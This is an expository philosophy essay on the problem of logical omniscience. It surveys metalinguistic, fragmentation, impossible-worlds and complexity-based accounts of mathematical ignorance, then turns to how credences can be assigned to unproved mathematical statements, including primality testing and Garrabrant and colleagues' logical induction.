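Robert Stalnaker defended Hintikka's model by arguing that mathematical ignorance is really ignorance about words. On his view, roughly, believing a statement means being in a state that, under ideal conditions, you would be in only if the statement were true, and because it was true. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, explain that this view implies logical omniscience. When a statement is true, all its consequences are true too, so a state that depends on the statement's truth in this way also depends on theirs. Stalnaker therefore had a reason beyond mathematical convenience to accept the model, but he had to explain why people seem to fall so far short of it.

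Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds. If the content of a belief is just the set of worlds where the belief is true, all mathematical truths have the same content, and everybody believes it. According to Stalnaker, people who seem not to know a mathematical truth actually don't know that a particular sentence expresses this content. Before 1903, nobody knew that the sentence "2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287" expressed a truth. The sentence is false in some possible worlds where its words and symbols mean something else, and a person can fail to rule those worlds out.

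This explains some cases well. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes someone walking around in a T-shirt who says, "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." He is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, so he is unsure only about how the Fahrenheit scale works. Similarly, someone who doubts that a dodecahedron has twelve faces may only be unsure what "dodecahedron" means.

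The linguistic explanation is less convincing in other cases. Bjerring and Tang cite the objection that a chess player who fails to spot a winning strategy hardly lacks linguistic knowledge. They also cite Hartry Field's argument about people who believe impossible things. One person believes that he can divide a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass, and another believes that a certain map needs more than four colours. Both beliefs are false in every possible world, but the first person picks up a compass and the second picks up coloured pencils. Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain this difference in behaviour.

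Hawke and colleagues distinguish such beliefs by their topics instead. "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds but concern different subjects, and on their account this difference affects what a person knows. They set aside what people can and can't compute, so their account isn't meant to explain why one consequence takes more work than another.

Stalnaker acknowledged another difficulty, which Lawrence Powers, Saul Kripke and Field had all raised in some form. Suppose a logic student knows that certain axioms express truths, and that a rule such as modus ponens, applied to sentences that express truths, always yields another that does. These are facts about words, and by Stalnaker's account she can know them. But they imply that every theorem she could derive from the axioms also expresses a truth. On Hintikka's model, she knows every consequence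 of what she knows, including what she knows about words, so she already knows which sentences are theorems.

### Minds in fragments

To avoid this result, Stalnaker added that a person may have several belief states at once, each of which guides her behaviour in different situations. David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, but Lewis did not believe everything, though Hintikka's model implies that he did. He explained that different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and never all at once.

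Each fragment has its own set of possible worlds and is consistent and logically omniscient. A person knows something if at least one fragment contains it. If one fragment contains A and another contains "if A then B", she may know both without knowing B, because she has not put them together. Mersenne might likewise have had one fragment containing the belief that the sentence "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" was true, and another containing his knowledge of how to multiply.

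Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have applied the idea to decisions. In an example that Bjerring and Tang take from them, two people look for an English word that fits the pattern "_ _ _ _ M T". Both know the word "dreamt", can spell it, would use it correctly in an essay, and would say yes if asked whether it ends in "mt". But only one thinks of it while working on the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent each person with a table that gives a separate, coherent set of probabilities for each kind of situation. The table for the person who misses the word has one row for when it has come to mind and another for when it hasn't.

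The crossword and railway cases both fit this account because the person has failed to bring together things she knows. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, accepts that such cases are common but denies that they explain all missed consequences. He imagines someone attempting a difficult derivation with all the premises written on the page in front of her. She is considering them together, so they should all be in the same fragment, but she can't see most of what follows from them. She could even join them into one long sentence with "and". On the fragmentation account, that easy step would be all she needed to know every consequence.

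Bjerring and Tang raise a similar objection that applies even if Stalnaker appeals to both ignorance about words and fragmentation. Suppose a single fragment contains some premises and the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them. The premises express truths and the rules hold in every world of the fragment. Under these rules, if sentences of certain forms express truths, so does the next sentence in the derivation. Since possible worlds are consistent and complete, the next sentence expresses a truth in all of them. The same argument applies to each later sentence, including the conclusion, so the person knows the conclusion in that fragment. Two premises and the standard rules for "not" and "if" are enough to derive extremely complicated theorems.

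Stalnaker's defenders could reply that no fragment ever contains the premises and the rules together. Then a person may know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, but we can't predict that she will conclude that it does. To account for enough ignorance, the defenders would have to divide people's minds so finely that they could no longer explain how people draw easy conclusions. Elga and Rayo say they don't mean their fragments to correspond neatly to parts of a realistic psychology, so it isn't a problem for them that nobody has found such tiny compartments in the mind. But they do want to explain basic logical competence. They think, for instance, that someone who understands "and" would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

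Another reply is that a person can know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it, as often happens to students with long formulas. Bjerring and Tang answer that students usually fail because they haven't grasped a formula's structure, whereas in their argument the person understands every premise. Elga and Rayo could add that a conclusion counts as obvious only when the person has it in mind. But if she already has "S" and "T" in mind and has just concluded "S and T", it is hard to see why she couldn't also conclude "T and (S and T)".

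The objection seems to me to succeed against any account that treats a fragment as a set of possible worlds. People can understand every sentence of a derivation and still lose track of the argument halfway through, but a set of worlds has no halfway point at which this could happen.

### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka himself proposed a different solution in 1975. If the trouble is that every world is logically possible, we can add some that are not. Mersenne's beliefs would then leave open worlds where 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and in some of these 0 would still differ from 1.

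The simplest way to allow impossible worlds is to count any set of sentences as a world, where the sentences in the set are true and all others are false. For any two different sentences, there is then a world where the first is true and the second is false. So a person can know "it is raining and it is cold" without knowing "it is raining", and what a person knows is again an arbitrary list of sentences. Hintikka wanted only impossible worlds that look possible. Lewis agreed that he could reason about subtly impossible situations while rejecting blatantly impossible ones, but said he didn't understand how to draw the distinction.

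Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proved that, under some standard conditions, no such distinction will do the job. He considers people who are competent but not omniscient, in the sense that they never miss anything they could infer from what they know in one step. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if it contains a sentence and its negation, or if one step is enough to derive such a pair. An inconsistency that takes more steps to expose is subtle. These four sentences, for example, are subtly inconsistent:

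- It is Saturday.
- It is raining.
- If it is Saturday, then if it is raining, the match is off.
- The match is not off.

From the first and third sentences we can infer that if it is raining, the match is off. If we add that it is raining, we can infer that the match is off, which contradicts the fourth sentence. Finding the contradiction takes two steps, so someone who can take only one might not notice it.

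Now suppose that these sentences are all true in some world. Bjerring requires worlds to be complete, which means that every sentence or its negation is true in each world. So either "if it is raining, the match is off" or its negation is true in this world, and the inconsistency is blatant in both cases. If the conditional is true, then, since it is raining, one step yields that the match is off, which contradicts the fourth sentence. If its negation is true, one step from the first and third sentences contradicts that negation.

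The general proof uses the same idea. In a complete world without a blatant inconsistency, every sentence built from others with "not" or "if" must have the truth value a truth table would give it, because any mismatch would be exposed in a single step. One row of the table gives the basic sentences the same values as this world, so every sentence true in the world is also true in that row. Sentences that are all true in one row are consistent, so the world is logically possible. Every complete world that is not possible must therefore contain a blatant inconsistency.

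This leaves two options if worlds are complete. We can exclude blatantly impossible worlds, which excludes all impossible worlds and restores omniscience. Or we can include them, and then the model no longer guarantees even one step of competence. Bjerring's choice of one step keeps the proof simple, but the result holds for any definition of "blatant" that covers a few elementary conflicts, such as the one between A, "if A then B" and "not B".

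Bjerring leaves open a third option, which is to give up completeness. A subtle inconsistency can stay hidden in a world that doesn't settle whether "if it is raining, the match is off" is true. But a competent person should also be able to rule out a world that is too incomplete, such as one where "A and B" is true and nothing else is settled, since A plainly follows. So we would need to know how much a world may leave unsettled.

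Jago offers an answer based on vagueness. His worlds make some sentences true and some false, and may leave the rest without a truth value. He ranks each impossible world by the size of the smallest proof that shows it to be inconsistent. A world where "it is windy and snowing" is true but "it is snowing" is false has rank 2. If "A or B" and "not A" are true and B is false, the rank is 4. The higher a world's rank, the more plausible it is that a person might not have ruled it out, and consistent worlds rank above the others. Jago compares this scale to height. Some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't, but no exact height separates them. Likewise, no exact rank separates the worlds a rational person might take seriously from those she couldn't.

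Suppose a long chain of trivial steps leads from axioms that someone knows to a theorem that she doesn't. Her knowledge must end somewhere along the chain, but it seems wrong to say of any particular step that she knows what comes before it and not what comes after. Jago compares this to judging how many sweets a party guest can take without being greedy. Three is not greedy and a thousand is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. He proves that in his models, a person never definitely fails to know a trivial consequence of what she definitely knows. If she does fail to know one, it is indeterminate whether she knows it, so nobody is in a position to identify the failure.

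This explains well why both omniscience and ordinary competence seem hard to give up. But people do sometimes seem to miss trivial consequences definitely, for instance when their minds wander. Jago replies that a person can believe something without having thought of it explicitly, and that a good test is whether she would agree if asked while paying attention. That accounts for the wandering mind but not for how far along the chain a particular person will get, which Jago's ranks aren't meant to predict. They describe what the meanings of logical words require of a rational person, and he says explicitly that they don't measure how obvious an inconsistency is to anyone.

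### Knowing how to answer

Stalnaker noticed that the phrasing of a question can affect whether a person seems to know the answer. Many people could soon say yes if asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591. As Aaronson notes, the product is (40 + 3) × (40 − 3), which equals 1600 − 9. The same people would probably struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1591. Yet 43 and 37 are prime, so both questions are about the same fact. If a person can answer only the first, does that person know what the factors are?

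Aaronson proposes that we consider families of questions instead of single ones. When we ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, we are asking whether she has a method for answering a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions in a reasonable time. The question about 43 × 37 belongs to the family "is x times y equal to z?", which anyone who has learned long multiplication can answer quickly. The other question belongs to the family "what are the prime factors of z?", for which nobody knows a fast method. So a person can know how to answer the first kind of question but not the second.

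Under this proposal, people can combine the fast methods they know without becoming omniscient, whereas combining obvious inferences led to omniscience in Hintikka's model. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed some simple functions, including addition and multiplication, and some ways to make new functions from them, such as feeding the output of one into another or repeating a function a limited number of times. Exponentiation is not on the list, because its result may have too many digits to write down. With a suitable list, the functions we can make are exactly those computable in polynomial time. Someone who could combine these methods without limit would still be unable to compute most functions.

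Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. The first is that it only moves the problem, because it doesn't explain how a person who already knows every fast method could learn a new one. He answers that she may be able to compute something without knowing that she can, or know a method without knowing which questions it answers. He admits that this needs its own explanation. But some ignorance needs no such explanation, because when no fast method exists, there is none she could have overlooked.

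The second objection is that any question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family "is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and also to "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find very easy. Aaronson replies that a person knows the answer if she has a fast method for some family and recognises that the question belongs to it. This seems right, but it depends heavily on recognition, which the theory of algorithms does not explain.

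The third objection is that people face particular questions of limited size. The number of steps needed to play perfect chess grows exponentially with the size of the board, which explains why nobody can do it. But on an ordinary board the number is fixed, perhaps at 10⁶⁰, and an algorithm with a fixed number of steps counts as running in polynomial time. Aaronson gives the usual answer, that conclusions about how running times grow are rarely irrelevant in practice, and that we can rely on them until we have a reason not to.

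The contrast between families of questions explains why factoring becomes hopeless for very large numbers, but not why someone hesitates over 1591. Trial division by primes finds the factor 37 on the twelfth attempt, which may take a few minutes but is within reach of anyone who can divide. Even Cole's factorisation takes a modern computer only a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*.

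Equating knowledge with having a method has another problem. Like D'Agostino's definition of holding information, it credits an exam candidate with answers she hasn't worked out yet and can't write down. Aaronson thinks complexity theory has dealt with the limiting case, where the questions grow without end, and that this is a sensible place to start, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem of omniscience.

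### Having information and getting at it

In 2026 Schwarz argued that most of this debate has focused on the wrong thing. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that lets his opponent force checkmate in two. A friend later explains that the opponent can move the bishop to a certain square, that the player then has only two possible replies, and that each allows a different checkmate. None of these steps is new to the player. He knew where the bishop could go and how he could reply, so the explanation only helps him see what he already knew.

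Schwarz found the same thing when he explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number and a + b leave the same remainder when divided by 3. He writes that she could not have said of any step that she hadn't known it. She also didn't learn anything about the meanings of words.

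He concludes that people in such cases have all the information they need but can't get at it in a form they can use. Impossible worlds don't describe this well. If the chess player left open an impossible world where his move was safe, it is hard to say what that world was like, since he knew that the bishop could reach its square and that he would then have only two replies. Jago could answer that the world doesn't specify what happens after those replies, but this would only restate that the player hadn't worked it out, without explaining why.

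Schwarz thinks that fragmentation comes closer, because it allows for people failing to put together what they know. But the fragmentation models he is aware of can't explain why someone who easily combines two or three facts fails with seven or eight. Another difficulty is that people store information in various forms and have to find it and convert it into the form the situation requires. The second crossword puzzler, for example, can retrieve "dreamt" from its meaning but not from its last two letters.

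A model of access would have to explain several things that the other accounts leave out, including how the number of facts involved affects whether a person can combine them, and why she can answer one question about a fact but not another. Having met a fact before is neither necessary nor sufficient for answering quickly. Aaronson points out that most people have probably encountered the fact that 91 is composite but may need time to recall it, whereas they can see at once that 83,190 is composite, though they have probably never considered that number. The model would have to cover action as well as speech, since a person can reveal the same kind of failure by making a bad move or by complaining about her change after miscounting it. It would also have to make some consequences available to everyone, so that nobody could know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that he is late.

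The word "access" fits Mersenne's case less clearly. The puzzler had stored the word "dreamt" in memory, but Mersenne had never stored the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 in any form. If someone had shown him Cole's multiplication, he could have agreed with each line, as the chess player agrees with each step of his friend's explanation, but the two factors would still have surprised him. Schwarz allows that converting information from one form to another may be too hard, and one could describe factoring as a very hard conversion. But a model that covers both cases would need to distinguish searching one's memory from doing a calculation that nobody has done before, because practice at recalling words would not have helped Mersenne.

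Schwarz would like such a model to make no assumptions about how the mind works in detail, such as that people store information as sentences. He is not sure this is possible, because which consequences a person misses may depend on facts about her brain that have no simple description in terms of what she believes and wants.

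## Can an underived consequence have a probability?

In 1875, nobody knew whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. A mathematician who trusted Mersenne might have bet heavily that it was, while a more cautious one might have wanted even odds. Under standard probability theory, both would have been mistaken. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the number is composite, so the theory requires a credence of 0 that it is prime.

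### Why coherence rules out doubt about theorems

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, states coherence as three conditions. If P(A) is a person's credence in A, then:

1. P(A) = 1 if A is trivially true, like "it will rain or it will not".
2. P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent.
3. P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Two sentences are equivalent if each follows from the other, however long the proof. All logical truths are equivalent to one another, so they all have a credence of 1.

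The third condition extends this to mathematics. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) is at least P(A). A proof in arithmetic uses only finitely many axioms, and we can join them into one long sentence. Anyone who is certain of that sentence must also be certain of the theorem.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended coherence in the 1920s and 1930s by treating credences as prices. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in A should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. If her prices are incoherent, a bookmaker can trade tickets with her in a combination, called a Dutch book, that loses her money whatever happens. In 1875, one ticket on 2⁶⁷ − 1 being prime was enough for a Dutch book, because it could not pay out. The bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer doesn't. As Garrabrant and colleagues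 report, Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard of coherence is implausibly strict.

Coherence leaves some room for doubt about mathematics. The Peano axioms neither prove nor refute Paris and Harrington's strengthened Ramsey theorem, so a person who is certain of those axioms and nothing more can coherently be unsure about it. But coherence requires her to have a credence of 0 or 1 in any claim that a finite calculation would settle, such as the claim that the millionth digit of pi is 7.

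### No program can be coherent about arithmetic

No program can calculate coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic, even with unlimited time for each one. This counts against defending coherence as an ideal that faster computers would bring us closer to.

To see why, take a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, and suppose that a program could calculate P(A) for every sentence A to any accuracy we like, where P is coherent and gives the theory's axioms a credence of 1. We could then build a sorter that calculates a sentence's credence to within 0.1 and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Sentences the theory proves have a credence of 1, so they get a "yes", and sentences it refutes have a credence of 0, so they get a "no". The sorter may answer either way about sentences that the theory neither proves nor refutes.

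Now we write another program, D, that gives the sorter the sentence "D prints 0" and then makes the answer wrong. (Programmers have a standard technique for letting a program refer to its own code.) If the sorter answers "yes", D prints 1, and if it answers "no", D prints 0. In both cases D stops after finitely many steps, and basic arithmetic can prove what such a program prints. So after a "yes", the theory refutes "D prints 0", and after a "no", the theory proves it. Either answer is wrong, so the sorter can't exist, and neither can the program that calculates P. Logicians call the provable and refutable sentences computably inseparable.

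Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose we go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping a positive credence that everything accepted so far is true. If P were computable, a program could do this and would produce a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, which Gödel showed no program can do.

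Mercier and colleagues wanted a logic of scientific reasoning that met two demands made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Its language had to be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities had to be accessible to its users. They found that the closest we can get to a computable P is a program that makes a series of guesses about each credence. The guesses eventually approach a coherent value, but nobody can tell at any stage how far they are from it.

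### What mathematicians do anyway

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem in 1967. He observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

Yuan suggests that most people would give each possible value of the googolth digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often.

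Mathematicians also estimate probabilities for conjectures, such as the conjecture that there are only five Fermat primes, which are primes of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. The numbers of this form for n from 0 to 4 are prime, and the next 28 are composite. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln N numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat each remaining number of this form as a random number of its size, its chance of being prime is about 1.44/2ⁿ. Adding these chances from n = 33 onwards gives about one in three billion. Kent Boklan and John Conway used a more careful argument of this kind to support the conjecture.

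Sometimes a new theorem raises confidence in an older conjecture, as Zhang's did for the twin prime conjecture. In 2013 he proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, a bound that the conjecture lowers to 2. Nobody had previously proved such a result for any fixed bound. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising credences, gives the credence in a conjecture T after learning a result Z as

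P(T | Z) = P(Z | T) × P(T) / P(Z)

A coherent person who is certain of the axioms from which Zhang's result, Z, follows already had P(Z) = 1 before Zhang proved it. P(Z | T) is then also 1, so P(T | Z) = P(T), and the proof doesn't change that person's probability for T.

David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, gives another example. The Poincaré conjecture is a claim about three-dimensional spaces that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. According to the mathematician John Morgan, experts didn't agree on whether it was true until William Thurston formulated a broader conjecture that implies it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture didn't directly support Poincaré's, but it convinced people of both. Morgan called this paradoxical, and Corfield disagrees. If A implies B, becoming more confident in A is a good reason to become more confident in B. This is one of the laws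 of coherence, so a theory that allows for uncertainty about theorems shouldn't simply discard those laws.

### Can a falsehood have a credence of one half?

One argument against assigning probabilities to underived consequences relies on the principle that a contradiction implies everything. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and someone has a credence of 0.5 that it is even. Together with the definition of pi, "the digit is even" leads to a contradiction, so it implies that 0 = 1. Her credence in a consequence can't be lower than her credence in the statement that implies it, so she should have a credence of at least 0.5 that 0 = 1, which is absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues give a similar argument about a true claim. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a coherent person must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

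The same reasoning seems to forbid betting on a covered coin. Suppose the coin shows tails. Logicians count a conditional as true whenever its first part is false, so "if the coin shows heads, then 0 = 1" is true. If the truth of that conditional limited a person's credence, she could not have a credence of 0.5 in heads either. The natural answer is that she doesn't know the conditional is true, because she hasn't seen the coin. The same answer applies to the person betting on the digit, because she hasn't computed it and so doesn't know that her conditional is true.

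A defender of coherence can point out that the conditional about the digit is true in every possible world, while the one about the coin is true only in worlds where the coin shows tails. That difference matters to the person betting only if she can recognise which conditionals are true in every possible world. So the argument assumes that she is logically omniscient and can't show that she ought to be. Once she has computed the digit, she knows the conditional, and a credence of 0.5 would be absurd.

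### Fifty rounds of a primality test

Cryptographers regularly treat numbers as prime without proof, often relying on a test that Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s. To test an odd number n, one halves n − 1 until the result, d, is odd. One then picks a random positive number a below n and finds the remainder when a to the power d is divided by n. To get further remainders, one repeatedly squares the latest remainder and divides by n, doing this one time fewer than the number of halvings. If n is prime, the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. If neither holds, n is certainly composite. Otherwise, n passes this round of the test.

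For example, 221 is 13 × 17. Halving 220 twice gives 55, so each round produces two remainders, from dividing a^55 and a^110 by 221. If a is 137, the remainders are 188 and 205, which shows that 221 is composite. If a is 174, they are 47 and 220, so 221 passes. Only six of the 220 possible choices of a let it pass.

Rabin proved that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the possible random choices let it pass a round of the Miller–Rabin primality test. Each round uses a fresh random choice, so the number passes 50 rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁵⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁰.

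A composite number passes 50 rounds with a probability of at most 4⁻⁵⁰, but this is not the probability that a number that has passed is composite. The difference is easier to see with a single round. About one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime. If a quarter of the composite ones passed, about 86 composite numbers would pass for every prime, so a number that passed would have only a little over a 1% chance of being prime, not 75%. Most composite numbers pass much less often than Rabin's limit allows, but the limit alone guarantees no more than this. After 50 rounds, the rarity of primes hardly matters, because the probability that a number that passed is composite is still below 10⁻²⁷.

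This calculation needs a starting credence. If somebody drew the number at random, one in 345 is an ordinary empirical probability. But for a particular number, such as 2⁶⁷ − 1, only the choices of a are random. A coherent person would already have a credence of 0 or 1 that the number is prime, and no test result could change it. So anybody who turns 4⁻⁵⁰ into a credence about a particular number must have started with a credence between 0 and 1 in a mathematical statement that she could not yet prove or refute.

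### Probabilities that change with thought

The statistician I. J. Good recognised by 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience. He later proposed "dynamic" probabilities, which can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of her chances can change as she analyses a position, although the pieces haven't moved. Good's idea describes what people do, but it doesn't determine how much a given piece of thinking should change a probability.

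In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that a person's credences should only have to be coherent with what she has worked out, and he weakened the Dutch book standard to match. If A implies B, her credence in B may be lower than her credence in A until she knows about the implication. She may even be certain of A and of "if A then B" while doubting B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what credence she should have before she finds the proof. For someone who has worked out nothing about the googolth digit of pi, being 90% confident that it is a 9 would be as acceptable as being 10% confident.

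Daniel Garber used a similar idea in 1983 to address the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour had called attention to in 1980. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But they were already certain of the evidence, so by Bayes' theorem it could not raise their credence in anything, just as Zhang's result could not raise a coherent person's.

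Garber's solution was to treat "the theory implies the evidence" as a separate statement that a person can be unsure about. Einstein learned nothing new about Mercury in 1915, but he learned that his theory explained its orbit, and this logical discovery could raise his credence in the theory.

Corfield illustrates the idea with a mathematical example. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% confident that it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but not that your formula gives it. If the formula is right, it must pass this check. Suppose you had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but passing anyway. Then your credence that it would pass was 60%, and learning that it does pass raises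 your credence in the formula to 50/60, or about 83%.

The example shows how learning a consequence can support a theory, but the 83% depends on 0.1, which Corfield simply chose. Garber's rules likewise allow a logical discovery to raise a credence without fixing the size of the increase. They also explain the effect of making the discovery better than the support that remains afterwards. Physicists today are certain of Mercury's orbit and certain that general relativity explains it, yet they still cite the orbit as evidence for the theory. For future work, Mercier and colleagues suggest a similar rule under which a person who has learned A and learned that A implies B must be certain of B, but needn't know every theorem.

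In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed that a person assign probabilities to a limited stock of sentences she is considering, and that these probabilities have to respect only the deductions she can carry out within that stock. If the stock contains the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi but not the steps of the calculation, she can give each value a probability of 1/10. If she adds the steps, the stock contains the proof, and she has to give the correct value a probability of 1. This explains why her credence may change when she considers a question in more detail. But until she adds the steps, Gaifman's proposal, like Hacking's rule, allows many different credences.

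### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, also restricts the Dutch book argument, but it limits the bookmakers' computing power rather than relying on what the person has worked out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as an answer to the question of how to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. The paper raises this question about FairBot, a program that distinguishes only between what it has proved and what it hasn't. FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove, within a set budget, that the other will cooperate too.

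The set-up has three parts:

- A **deductive process** announces theorems over time. For instance, on day n it might have announced every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
- A **market** sets a price between $0 and $1 each day for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
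- **Traders** are programs that place orders to buy and sell shares. On day n, a trader may take an amount of time that is polynomial in n to write its orders, which can depend on all prices so far, including that day's.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks a few dollars before the deductive process outputs the theorem. From then on it makes 50 cents every day, so its total profit grows without limit.

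Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has output "A or B", at least one set of shares must be worth $10, so the trader has made at least $5.

To cover such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys the truth tables and agrees with the theorems announced so far, and they value a trader's holdings under each one. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Someone who sets prices this way can still lose money to a bookmaker who knows more, but no polynomial-time strategy can win unlimited amounts from her while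 risking only a limited amount.

### How to find the prices

It isn't obvious that such prices exist, because traders react to them. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each order to change continuously with the prices. A trader can't switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents, but has to reduce its order gradually, so at some price it does neither.

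The algorithm starts with a single trader. An adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot make a profit. A program can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most a dollar in total.

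The algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into a single trader. It lists them, gives each a budget to prevent unlimited debts, and scales down their orders more the further down the list they are. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so the algorithm only has to set prices that the combined trader can't exploit.

### A tenth for every digit

The Ackermann function grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write out in full. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to pick digits of pi that are hard to compute. Their nth sentence is "The digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7." Such sentences are short but take enormously long to check.

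Suppose 7s make up a tenth of these digits, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite selection in which 7s make up a different share. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows.

To see why, suppose the price kept falling below 9 cents. A trader could buy a share whenever it did, holding no more than one undecided share at a time to limit its risk. About a tenth of the shares would pay $1, so each would be worth 10 cents on average, and the trader would average more than a cent of profit per share. It could repeat this forever and so exploit the market. If the price kept rising above 11 cents, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares instead.

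This result supports the credence that Savage's bettor wanted to have. The price also approaches 10 cents long before anyone could compute the digits. A related theorem concerns sentences that all turn out to be provable. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take longer and longer to run. If nobody can prove that it always does so, the only way to check a particular case may be to run the program. Even so, the price of "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

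Judging such credences by their results can be difficult. Suppose a list starts with one sentence saying that a distant digit of pi is even, then has ten copies of a sentence saying the same of another digit, a hundred copies for a third, and so on. Someone who can't predict the digits should have a credence of 0.5 in each sentence. But if the latest digit is even, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of its block will be true, and her credences will look badly wrong even though she had no way to improve them.

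The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it at a low price and selling it at a high one. The limits of these prices are coherent. This is consistent with the proof that coherent credences are uncomputable, because a program can calculate each day's prices, which may be incoherent, but no program can calculate the limits.

### Guarantees without a date

The theorems about logical inductors do not specify how many days it takes for the prices to become good. A logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days, because a trader can gain only a limited amount from the change without taking greater risks. So a logical inductor could price "the googolth digit of pi is a 9" at 99 cents for the first trillion days.

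The algorithm is also very slow. To find each day's prices, it tries possible sets of prices one after another and checks each against every way of assigning true and false to the sentences being traded. There can be as many of these assignments as rows in a truth table for those sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also say that it can't choose which questions to work on, so someone who urgently needs an answer can't direct its computation to that question.

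Mercier and colleagues criticize credences that a program can only approach in the limit. Their criticism applies to the final prices in logical induction, which they don't cite. They accept that statisticians often rely on long-run guarantees, but statisticians usually know how quickly their estimates improve as samples grow, and nobody has a similar guarantee for these credences. They write that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". The results about digits partly answer this criticism, since they concern the price on day n and not only the final one. But they give no rate either, so a person still can't tell how much to trust the price on a particular day.

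Even in the limit, the market can price a known truth below $1. If the deductive process uses only the Peano axioms, the price for the nth case of the strengthened Ramsey theorem approaches $1, but the price for the general theorem, which those axioms can't prove, converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that confidence in a general statement should approach certainty as one confirms all its cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both meet this condition and approach coherence. Mercier and colleagues explain why a related condition is demanding. If the credence that some number has a property must be the limit of the credences that one of the first n numbers has it, then every truth of arithmetic gets a credence of 1 and every falsehood gets 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can even define which sentences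 of arithmetic are true.

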